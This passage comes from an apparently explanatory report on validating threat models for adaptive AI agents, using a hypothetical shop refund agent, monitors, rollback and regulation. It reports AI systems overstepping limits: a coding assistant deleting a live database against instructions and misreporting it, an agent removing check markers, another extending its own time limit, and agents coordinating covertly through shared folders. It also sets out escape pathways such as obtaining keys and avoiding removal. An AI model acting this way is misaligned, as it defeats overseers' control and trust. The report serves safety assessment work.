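- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes harm elsewhere
- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use

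Some of these behaviours are much easier to observe than others. Unusual network connections and requests for extra permissions can reveal an attempt to acquire resources. Identifying scheming requires judging what a system is trying to achieve, and two analysts could interpret the same record differently.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 means nobody has observed an indicator, and level 1 means indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

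One of their examples is hard to place on this scale. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that the deletion was irreversible. As an isolated incident, this fits level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to three indicators, and it involved apparent concealment and real harm, all signs of level 4. Their summary doesn't specify whether level 4 requires every condition, so organisations could assign different levels to the same event.

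Even a reliable sign can produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. Suppose one group of agents in 10,000 is heading for serious harm, and a sign appears in 95% of such groups but also in 1% of harmless ones. The sign will then produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. If the operator waits for a second, independent sign with the same error rates, nearly half the alarms will be real. But waiting delays the response, and signs that share a cause rule out fewer false alarms than this calculation implies.

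Most active agents had joined the Hugging Face attack within about three days of the message board's creation, so there may be little time to respond. Messages in folder names would have been a useful early sign only if someone with authority to stop the run had been watching the package store.

### Matching the tool to the question

| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
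| Simulation | How particular agents fail together, and where their behaviour changes within the tested range | The real failure rate, unless someone has checked the simulation against deployments |
| Population model | Whether numbers would grow or shrink, and which rates matter most | How individual agents behave, or whether its assumptions hold |
| Pathway with warning signs | Where an operator could notice and interrupt a known route to harm | How likely the route is, or which routes the analysts have missed |

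A team can combine the tools by testing its warning signs in simulation. For the pathway in the earlier table, it would simulate agent groups of different sizes and record how often each sign appears before unauthorised launches, how often it appears in harmless runs, and how much time remains to respond. If messages between agents usually appear two hours before the first launch and investigating an alert takes a day, the team needs an earlier sign or an automatic stop.

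## How to tell whether a threat model is right

Suppose two teams each build a threat model for the shop's refund agent. One team lists 30 ways the agent could cause a loss and the other lists 24, with 18 entries in common. Before relying on either list, the shop would want to know how repeatable it is, how much it covers and how useful it is.

Repeatability is whether different analysts reach the same result. Half of the 36 different entries in the two lists appear on both. Coverage is whether the analysis finds the failures that matter. Two teams that use the same checklist could agree on every entry and still miss the failure that costs the shop most. Usefulness is whether people make better decisions with the analysis than without it. A complete list may be too long for anyone to act on, while an incomplete one may lead the shop to install an independent refund check that prevents most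 of its losses.

### Five kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as depending on both the test and the claim someone wants to make. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also solve problems from a linear algebra textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. The paper takes five kinds of validity from psychological testing, and Reid and colleagues apply them to groups of agents. All five also apply to a threat model of the refund agent.

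Content validity is whether an assessment covers all the relevant cases. A threat model that considered only what customers type would leave out their ratings and the memory system's summaries. A threat model also has to cover states the agent has not reached yet, so analysts need to examine how changes enter the agent as well as what it does today. Assessors often cover only part of a subject. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation, in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred measures, and 15% covered both.

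A threat model has criterion validity if its results agree with an outside standard. Analysts can test its predictive validity by comparing its predictions with what happens in use. If it ranks copied refunds as more likely than leaked addresses, copied refunds should turn out to be more common. Analysts could also test its concurrent validity by comparing the ranking with another validated assessment of the same agent, but adaptive agents are so new that there may not be one.

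An assessment has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The shop can count unjustified refunds directly, but it can only infer something abstract like the agent's caution. Different measures of caution should agree, and they should not change just because the agent has become more skilled. Shao and colleagues faced this problem with SEAgent, which may have completed more harmful tasks after training partly because it had become better at tasks in general.

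Repeating a test does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if the refund agent saves its test conversations, the same test a month later will partly measure what the agent remembers from the first test.

A result has external validity if it holds in other settings. A threat model based on polite simulated customers may not hold for fraudsters. An adaptive agent's history is also part of its setting. If two shops install identical agents, the agents will have different memories after a month, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

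Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the result, including when it is wrong. If the threat model rates refund fraud as a low risk, the shop might stop requiring a manager to approve large refunds. If the rating was wrong, the shop would have removed the safeguard that could have caught the fraud.

### Suokas's three tests

In 1985, the safety researcher Jouko Suokas wrote a thesis on the reliability and validity of safety analysis. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) takes three practical tests from his work: comparison with operating experience, comparison with a parallel analysis, and expert review. It applies them to the risk barometer, a method that keeps updating the estimated risk of an oil or gas installation as the condition of its safety equipment changes.

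Assessors compare an analysis with operating experience by looking up accidents and near misses at similar installations and checking whether the analysis includes their causes. This can expose a pattern in the omissions, such as a method that finds broken parts but overlooks human error. For the risk barometer, the researchers used European, French and British accident databases. The record for AI agents is much shorter and mostly concerns older models. The comparison also can't reveal kinds of failure that have never happened or were never reported. Hindsight is another problem. Analysts who have read about OpenAI's message board will now include shared folders in their threat models, which is useful but doesn't show that their method would have found the risk beforehand.

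In a parallel analysis, a second team or method examines the same system. The risk barometer study compares the barometer with TEC2O, an established method, on how strongly their estimates respond to changes and how cautious those estimates are. Both methods add up weighted indicators, so they could agree and both be wrong if weighted sums represent the risk poorly. When two analyses disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

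Expert reviewers can find errors of reasoning that the other tests miss, but they may share the analysts' assumptions or see only the written report. They also disagree with each other. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes a review of a US government risk assessment of gluten in food. One reviewer mainly found basic failures to document the work, while another mainly found the subtle flaws that remain in a good assessment.

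### The record of quantitative risk analysis

Engineers have estimated the probability of accidents at nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous sites since the 1960s. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) observe that industry uses these estimates widely, but there is comparatively little academic research on whether they are valid. In *Conclusions*, the final chapter of a book on the subject, Aven (2012) finds that risk assessments do not in general meet the standards of reliability and validity. They can do so under certain conditions, which depend on whether the aim is to estimate risk accurately or to describe what the analysts are uncertain about.

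The best evidence on repeatability comes from exercises in which several teams assessed the same chemical installation. Rae and colleagues report that the teams estimated the likelihood of the same event, civilian deaths from a gas release, from the same source data. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000 and in some cases by a factor of a million, a gap such as that between once in a century and once in 100 million years.

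Rae and colleagues conclude that such estimates are not repeatable and so cannot be accurate enough to compare with a safety target. The teams were free to choose their methods, so a stricter procedure might have narrowed the range. But an operator who asks one consultant for an estimate usually doesn't know how much another consultant's would differ.

Disagreement between analysts might help people find hazards. Rae and colleagues suggest that hiring several analysts with different backgrounds could be a cost-effective way to learn about a system, even if their total risk figures vary wildly. They believe good quantitative analysis probably helps people design safer systems, but say they cannot show it. They found no controlled test of whether it improves safety more than similar work without numbers.

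Rae and colleagues sorted 78 flaws into four levels of maturity to help reviewers tell good assessments from bad ones. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws from the levels below.

| Level | Condition of the assessment | A typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts did it | The report does not describe the system's boundary |
| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty it was meant to study | The analysts assume that the system is safe if it behaves as designed |
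| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | The analysts use old data without checking that it still applies |
| 4. Sound | Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from limits in data and science | Smaller flaws remain |

The flaw at level 2 would be especially serious for the refund agent, which causes losses while pursuing the goal its designers intended, high ratings.

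Rae and colleagues compared their list of flaws with nine published reviews of real risk assessments, and 76 of the 78 appeared in at least one review. This shows that the flaws are realistic. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers added any missing flaws they found. They did not test whether assessments at higher levels predict accidents better. The levels are therefore a good guide to what a reviewer should check, but an assessment that passes could still miss an important hazard.

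No industry seems to validate its safety models more often than the others. In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Sadeghi and Goerlandt examined 151 articles published in *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. They found no relationship between whether researchers tried to validate a model and the model's type, the industry, the country or the stage of the system's life. With 151 articles spread over so many categories, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also covers only academic articles, and companies may validate more or less in private.

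### Controlled tests of threat modelling

Security researchers can test coverage more directly by giving people a design and comparing the threats they find with a reference list. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, 2015) tested STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six types of threat. The types are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than intended).

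The participants were 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree. About four in five of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats on the reference list. They found about 1.8 valid threats an hour. Professionals might do better. The study had no group using another method, so it doesn't show whether STRIDE is better or worse than the alternatives. But it does show why checking only the entries in a threat model can be misleading, since a reviewer who did that would have approved most of the students' entries without learning how many threats were missing.

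Published comparisons do not all favour STPA over older methods. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same system for avoiding car collisions and concluded that the two gave similar results. Diemert and Weber cite several studies that favour STPA, but Leveson and Thomas's claim that it has found more than older methods in every comparison is too strong, at least as a description of the published ones.

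STPA may produce a longer list than another method because some entries are duplicates or because its analysts were more skilled. Rae and colleagues suggest that counting the distinct causal chains each method finds would be a fairer measure. They add that only a controlled comparison could show that the method, rather than the analyst, caused the difference.

### What researchers tested for adaptive systems

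Diemert and Weber's trials on three systems show that people can apply their extension of STPA. They argue that it should be at least as effective as ordinary STPA because it keeps all the original steps. This is reasonable, but analysts with limited time may neglect other hazards while they answer the added questions. Diemert and Weber conclude that a preliminary evaluation suggests the method is repeatable and effective, but they did not formally test either property. Their evidence is mainly that they found the steps helpful themselves.

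They also describe the studies that would settle the matter. Several analysts could apply the extension independently, and a trial could assign some analysts to the extension and others to ordinary STPA. A longer study could compare the hazards analysts identified with those people reported over the system's life.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their 40 attacks on two assistants validate the predictive power of their threat matrix. But they wrote the attacks and assigned each one to a cell themselves, so the test doesn't show whether another team using the matrix would have thought of the same attacks. Their tables list attacks in 18 of the 25 cells, although they give the number as 20 in the text.

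The results don't support the matrix's severity ratings either. Lin and colleagues rate only 17 cells critical, so at least one of the 18 cells they tested has a lower rating. All 40 attacks persisted when Hermes wrote its own skills, so the attacks in that cell succeeded as often as the rest. To test the ratings, researchers would need harder attacks that succeed in some cells and fail in others.

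Ecological indicators have been tested even less. But Crawley and Tanaka state each assumption of their toy model separately, which makes the model easier to test. For example, they assume that the mix of agents doesn't change as the group grows. An experiment could refute this without letting a population grow out of control.

### A design for validating a threat model

As a first step, the shop could have someone outside the team store a dated, uneditable copy of its threat model before the agent goes into use. Each entry has to specify a cause, a route and a harm, because an entry like "the agent may behave unexpectedly" would match almost any incident. The analysts also estimate the probability that each route will appear within a set period, such as three months. They can update a working copy, but the test uses only the stored copy.

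Independent teams then repeat the analysis from the same documents, without seeing each other's work. Their overlap measures repeatability and also gives a rough estimate of what they all missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

**estimated total = (entries from team A × entries from team B) / entries in common**

For the two lists of 30 and 24 entries with 18 in common, the estimate is 40 failures. The teams found 36 between them, so about four remain to be found. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same difficult failures, the estimate will be too low.

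A more direct test is to have an outsider add known faults to a copy of the design before another team analyses it. The outsider might add a rule that saves highly rated conversations before anyone checks the refund, or a folder that several agents can edit. If the team finds 12 of 20 faults, its detection rate in the test is 60%, but its true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way would take roughly 90 faults. The faults also need to vary in difficulty, because obvious ones would make the method look better than it is.

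The shop can also plant faults in the running system, inside a sandbox. Reid and colleagues recommend that people who try to break a system be independent of its developers, or at least that their employer reward them for finding real problems. Otherwise, deadline pressure may discourage them from looking hard.

Once the agent is in use, the shop can compare the frozen predictions with incidents and near misses. One common way to score a probability is:

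**score = (p − o)²**

Here p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The shop should also compare its average score with that of a simple forecast, such as assuming that last quarter's rates will continue. OpenAI found that its simulation of a new model was no more accurate overall than a simple forecast of this kind.

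Near misses matter because a good threat model can lead people to prevent the losses it predicts, which makes it look wrong. For example, if the analysts predict copied refunds and the shop installs a check that blocks them, no money is lost. But the check's records would show that the agent kept requesting improper refunds. The shop can also run the agent in a sandbox with the check switched off to find out whether the predicted loss would have occurred.

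The final count is the number of failures that were not in the frozen copy. If the shop records 25 incidents and near misses in three months, and 17 followed a route on the list, the threat model covered 68% of them. The eight it missed are the most useful part of the result, especially if several have the same cause. The shop should also weigh these eight by harm, since one of them could do more harm than the other 24 incidents and near misses combined.

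People who don't know which team wrote an entry should decide whether an incident matches it. If the shop uses a language model to sort thousands of records, Reid and colleagues advise checking its judgments against those of human reviewers and repeating the check whenever the system changes meaningfully. The refund agent will also change during the three months, a problem the next section covers.

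To test whether the threat model is useful, which none of these steps does, a company with many shops could give it to a random half of them and give the other half the same number of hours to prepare in their usual way. It would then compare losses, the cost of safeguards, and the number of customers wrongly refused a refund. If there are too few shops to show a clear difference in losses, the company could plant the same weaknesses in every shop's design and count how many the staff fix before release. This is weaker evidence, but it still measures what people do with the analysis.

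### Harms too rare to count

Outcome data can't settle predictions about very rare disasters. Rae and colleagues consider an estimate that a plant will have an accident once in a million years. Forty years without an accident is negligible evidence that the estimate is right. Even if the true rate were once in 10,000 years, a hundred times higher, the plant would have a 99.6% chance of operating for 40 years without one.

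The usual reply is that a disaster has intermediate steps, and many of those are common enough to test. Suppose a group of agents can cause serious harm only if they find a way to communicate, obtain keys to cloud computing, start new agents, and avoid removal. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps:

**0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 runs**

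An assessor would need about 6,000 complete runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. With 100 runs of each step, or 400 in all, the assessor could roughly estimate every number in the calculation.

Each test has to start in the state the previous step would leave. Agents that have already obtained keys and pooled their discoveries may be much better at avoiding removal than agents that start fresh. If their chance of avoiding it were 0.5 and that of fresh agents 0.05, testing this step with fresh agents would make the whole sequence seem a tenth as likely as it is.

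A laboratory could test Crawley and Tanaka's threshold in a similar way. In their example, where the critical size is about 463 agents, the model gives a success rate of 10% for 16 agents and about 18% for 256. The laboratory could run 256 agents in isolation and see whether the rate rises as predicted. With 200 attempts, it could probably tell 18% from 10%. If the rate stayed at 10%, the laboratory would have good reason to doubt the predicted threshold without having approached 463 agents.

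Tests of intermediate steps are better at refuting a threat model than confirming it. They cannot reveal a route to harm nobody has listed, and frequent minor failures may have different causes from rare major ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

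Some comparisons with outcomes are also less independent than they appear. Rae and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares estimates for frequent events inside a plant with actual results, then uses those results as inputs to its larger risk calculations. This can improve the inputs, but it doesn't test the final estimate.

The last step is often impossible to test, because nobody can let agents attack real organisations to measure the damage. An assessor can still report how often the earlier steps succeeded, under what conditions, and what the assessor assumed about the last one. An operator could decide from that report to close the shared folder or remove the cloud keys, without knowing whether the chance of disaster is one in 2,000 or one in two million.

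## Keeping an assessment valid while the system changes

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in 300 independent conversations and finds no unjustified refund. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%**

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But that result applies only to the version it tested, with the memories it had then, and to customers like those in the test. A week later the agent has new memories, so the shop needs a further argument before it can rely on the old result.

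### Carrying a result over an update

The old result is still useful if the shop can limit how much the update changed. The new version can fail only in conversations where the old version failed or where the two versions act differently, so:

**new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of conversations in which the versions differ**

The shop could estimate that share by running both versions on the same conversations and comparing their decisions. If the versions agree in all 300 conversations, the share is also below about 1%, and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 2%. Confidence in that limit falls to about 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. This assumes that customers have not changed and that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones.

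If the agent updates weekly, the limit rises by one percentage point a week and reaches 53% after a year. The agent may still be as safe as it was at the start, but the evidence no longer shows that it is.

Alternatively, the shop could run 300 new conversations every week, or 15,600 a year. Even then, a bad version could pass by luck in any of the 52 weeks. To be 95% confident that all 52 versions are below 1%, the shop would need about 690 clean conversations a week, or 36,000 a year.

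Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that some assurance work therefore has to continue while the system runs. One advantage is that there are fewer unknowns at runtime. The designer of a water heater has to consider every possible water temperature, but the heater can measure the actual one.

### Approving the options in advance

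Engineers can avoid retesting by letting a system choose only among configurations they have already tested. This covers types I and II in Diemert and Weber's classification.

Conditional safety certificates apply the idea to machines that must work with equipment their designers never saw. As *WAP* (2021) describes them, safety experts check the safety argument by hand and approve several variants, each with its own conditions. The machine carries the certificate in machine-readable form and evaluates the conditions as it runs.

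For example, a certificate might let a warehouse robot travel at two metres a second if the building's cameras are guaranteed to warn it of people within a fifth of a second, and at half a metre a second otherwise. When the robot enters a new building, its software checks the cameras' guaranteed warning time and sets the speed accordingly.

The certificate can't be relied on if the experts leave out a condition that matters. If they did not consider wet floors, the robot will have a valid certificate for a speed at which it can't stop on them. These certificates also need a list of variants, and nobody can write one that covers everything an agent might remember. *WAP* treats them as an "embryonic" form of a broader scheme.

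### Checking each change before it takes effect

When engineers can't approve every configuration beforehand, the managing system can check a new one before applying it. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that does this and also maintains an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers write most of the argument in advance and leave gaps for evidence about the current configuration. After each change, the managing system calculates which configurations meet the requirements, picks one and fills in the gaps.

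One test of ENTRUST used a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres within an energy limit, and to stop if it found no suitable configuration within two seconds. When two sensors degraded, it switched to the third and slowed from 2.8 to 2.1 metres a second. With its original settings, it would have taken only seven measurements every 10 metres. The other test used a currency-trading system that switched between outside services as they slowed down or became unreliable. In both tests, ENTRUST chose correctly after every simulated change.

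The run-time checks took less than two seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services. Calinescu's team consider the tool suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They did not test it in the real world, and they assume that the vehicle and its written requirements are correct. If the requirements left out a hazard, ENTRUST could produce a complete and up-to-date assurance argument even though the vehicle was unsafe.

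ENTRUST also depends on a simple probability model of how speed and sensor settings affect the measurements. No comparable model predicts how a new memory will affect a language model's decisions. The shop would have to run test conversations, again hundreds of them, before accepting each batch of memories.

### Updating the threat model automatically

ENTRUST updates the safety argument but does not look for new threats. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of tools that does part of that job. It builds attack-fault trees, fault trees that include attacks among the possible causes.

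An analyst first writes a fault tree for a hazard, such as a drone crashing into a person, and marks where an attack could contribute. SAFT-GT lists the software on the running drone, looks up its known vulnerabilities in a public database and attaches the relevant ones to the tree. It then takes a published estimate, p, of the chance that attackers will exploit each vulnerability, treats it as the chance within 30 days, and converts it to a rate:

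**λ = −ln(1 − p) / 30 days**

If p is 10%, the average time until a successful attack is about 285 days. SAFT-GT combines these rates into an average time until the hazard occurs and sends the result to the managing system, which can use it to choose a safer configuration.

On a laboratory quadcopter with 21 connected software components, SAFT-GT found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. A full run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and listing software packages. A reconfiguration requires a full run, but a software update or a new database entry requires only some of the steps. Of seven experts surveyed, six rated the approach relevant or very relevant overall, but six were neutral about whether it was applicable. The evaluation did not test whether the trees predict real attacks.

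Pekaric and colleagues advise using the failure times only to compare configurations. A longer time is safer, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed. SAFT-GT finds only recorded vulnerabilities, unless an expert adds others by hand. The paper leaves attacks on the adaptation mechanism to future work, a serious gap for adaptive systems. The trees describe components and data flows rather than learned behaviour, so an agent could develop a dangerous habit without any change to its tree.

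### Monitors and rollback

A monitor watches what a system does and blocks unsafe actions, without having to predict the effect of each change. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) considers using one for robots that learn new tasks from demonstrations. The monitor would stop any movement that breaks a safety requirement, whatever the robot has learned. The paper treats such checks as a complement to ordinary certification. The checks only work for requirements that a program can test, such as a speed limit near people.

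A monitor is unreliable if the system can change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 removed the markers that a check relied on, and the AI Scientist extended its own time limit. A monitor on another computer is still unreliable if it reads records that the agent writes. The shop's refund check should read requests directly from the payment system, use an account the agent can't access, and block all refunds if it stops working. Staff should also test it occasionally with a forbidden request to make sure it still blocks them.

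Rollback restores an earlier version after something goes wrong, but it can't recover money already paid out, and a harmful lesson may survive in a tool or another agent's notes. The cause may also lie outside the part the operator resets, as when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message boards after losing every message. The old test results apply to the restored version only if its customers and connected software have changed little, so the shop should retest it in current conditions.

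### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned advance approval into a regulatory procedure. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specified future changes along with the device. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

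- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it will apply to every device or differ between hospitals or patients.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

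The FDA issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The summary of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts.

Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain software that detects skin cancer, provided that each version finds at least 90% of cancers in a new test set. If a retrained version finds only 88%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer released it anyway, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could go to court to stop its sale.

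The 2024 text recommends including only a few specific, testable changes. It allows automatic updates and suggests setting clear limits on them. The plan corresponds to the update rule in the adaptation loop. The FDA approves it, and the manufacturer generally needs a new application to change it. The main weakness is that the pass marks cover only the harms someone thought to measure.

### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

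The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. CERRE is a think tank whose series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

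The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A hiring system that learns from its own decisions can create this kind of feedback loop, like the lender that never sees rejected applicants repay. A provider could address this by having people interview a random sample of rejected applicants.

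The Act sets no numerical limit for this duty. The duty's wording concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover a loop that is unstable but not biased, like the traffic forecast that swung further from the truth each day. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules more generally.

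Assessors who judge each system separately can miss changes in how systems work together. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients. The first system's provider then recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the monitoring system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. There may have been no substantial modification to either system.

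CERRE also points out that general-purpose assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in listed areas such as hiring. For AI in products that need outside approval under other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, which matches the timetable in Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

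### Events that should reopen a threat model

CERRE suggests grouping changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or the people responsible for it. Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Adaptive Security*, add newly discovered vulnerabilities and assumptions that turn out to be wrong. For the refund agent, a working list might be:

| Event | Example | What to recheck |
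|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The supplier replaces the underlying model | All tests of behaviour |
| New tool or permission | The agent can issue discount codes | Unsafe ways to use it, alone and with existing tools |
| New data source | The agent starts reading customers' attachments | Who can put text there, and whether the agent stores it |
| New users or purpose | The shop opens the agent to business customers | Whether the test conversations still resemble real ones |
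| Changed safeguard or oversight | Nobody reviews large refunds at weekends | Every scenario that relied on the safeguard |
| Change in a connected system | The order database labels returns differently | Decisions that use its data |
| Shift in behaviour | Refund requests double | The cause, by comparison with a copy that has no memories |
| Near miss | The payment check blocks an improper refund | Whether the threat model includes that route |
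| New vulnerability or outside incident | Another shop reports a memory attack | Whether the same attack works here |

Detecting a shift in behaviour requires a threshold. Suppose the agent normally requests a refund in 2% of its 500 daily conversations, or about 10 a day. An alarm set at 20 requests a day would go off by chance only about once a year. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off on about half of all days. The shop should keep comparing the figures with the original rate, not with last week's.

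Repeated events may mean that an assumption is wrong. Pasquale and colleagues describe a smart home where unknown devices keep joining the Wi-Fi network. Blocking each device deals with the immediate danger, but the underlying fault may be the assumption that an eight-character password is strong enough. The shop should also set an expiry date for the whole assessment, in case a change triggers none of its alarms.

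### The cost of reassessment and the case for restriction

If a person takes five minutes to review a test conversation, reviewing 300 a week takes 25 hours and reviewing 690 takes about 58. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 34 times a week. Testing each version with 300 conversations would produce about 10,000 a week to review. Automated judges would reduce the work, but people would still have to check the judges.

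Frequent alerts also use up people's attention. Pasquale and colleagues warn that a resident who receives an unexplained security request may lose trust in the system or lack the expertise to answer.

Reassessing only what has changed saves work when a system's parts are separate. CERRE explains that EU product guidance does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. This approach is much harder to apply to a retrained model, because training on one task can change how the model behaves on another. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training on harmless coding problems made models refuse less often to write malicious software.

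The shop could instead update the agent every three months. Four rounds of 300 conversations make 1,200 a year, compared with 15,600 for weekly updates. But freezing a system completely is also risky, as in the case of the underwater vehicle whose sensors degraded. A frozen agent may also keep known vulnerabilities or follow a policy the shop has since changed.

A better restriction limits which changes can happen without review. The shop could apply security fixes promptly after testing them, collect new memories for a quarterly review, and prevent the agent from changing the refund policy, the payment check or the rules for saving memories. The agent would learn more slowly. To see how much this matters, the shop could run a copy in a sandbox, update it weekly, and compare how well the two versions solve customers' problems. If the copy does little better, weekly learning isn't worth the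 extra testing.
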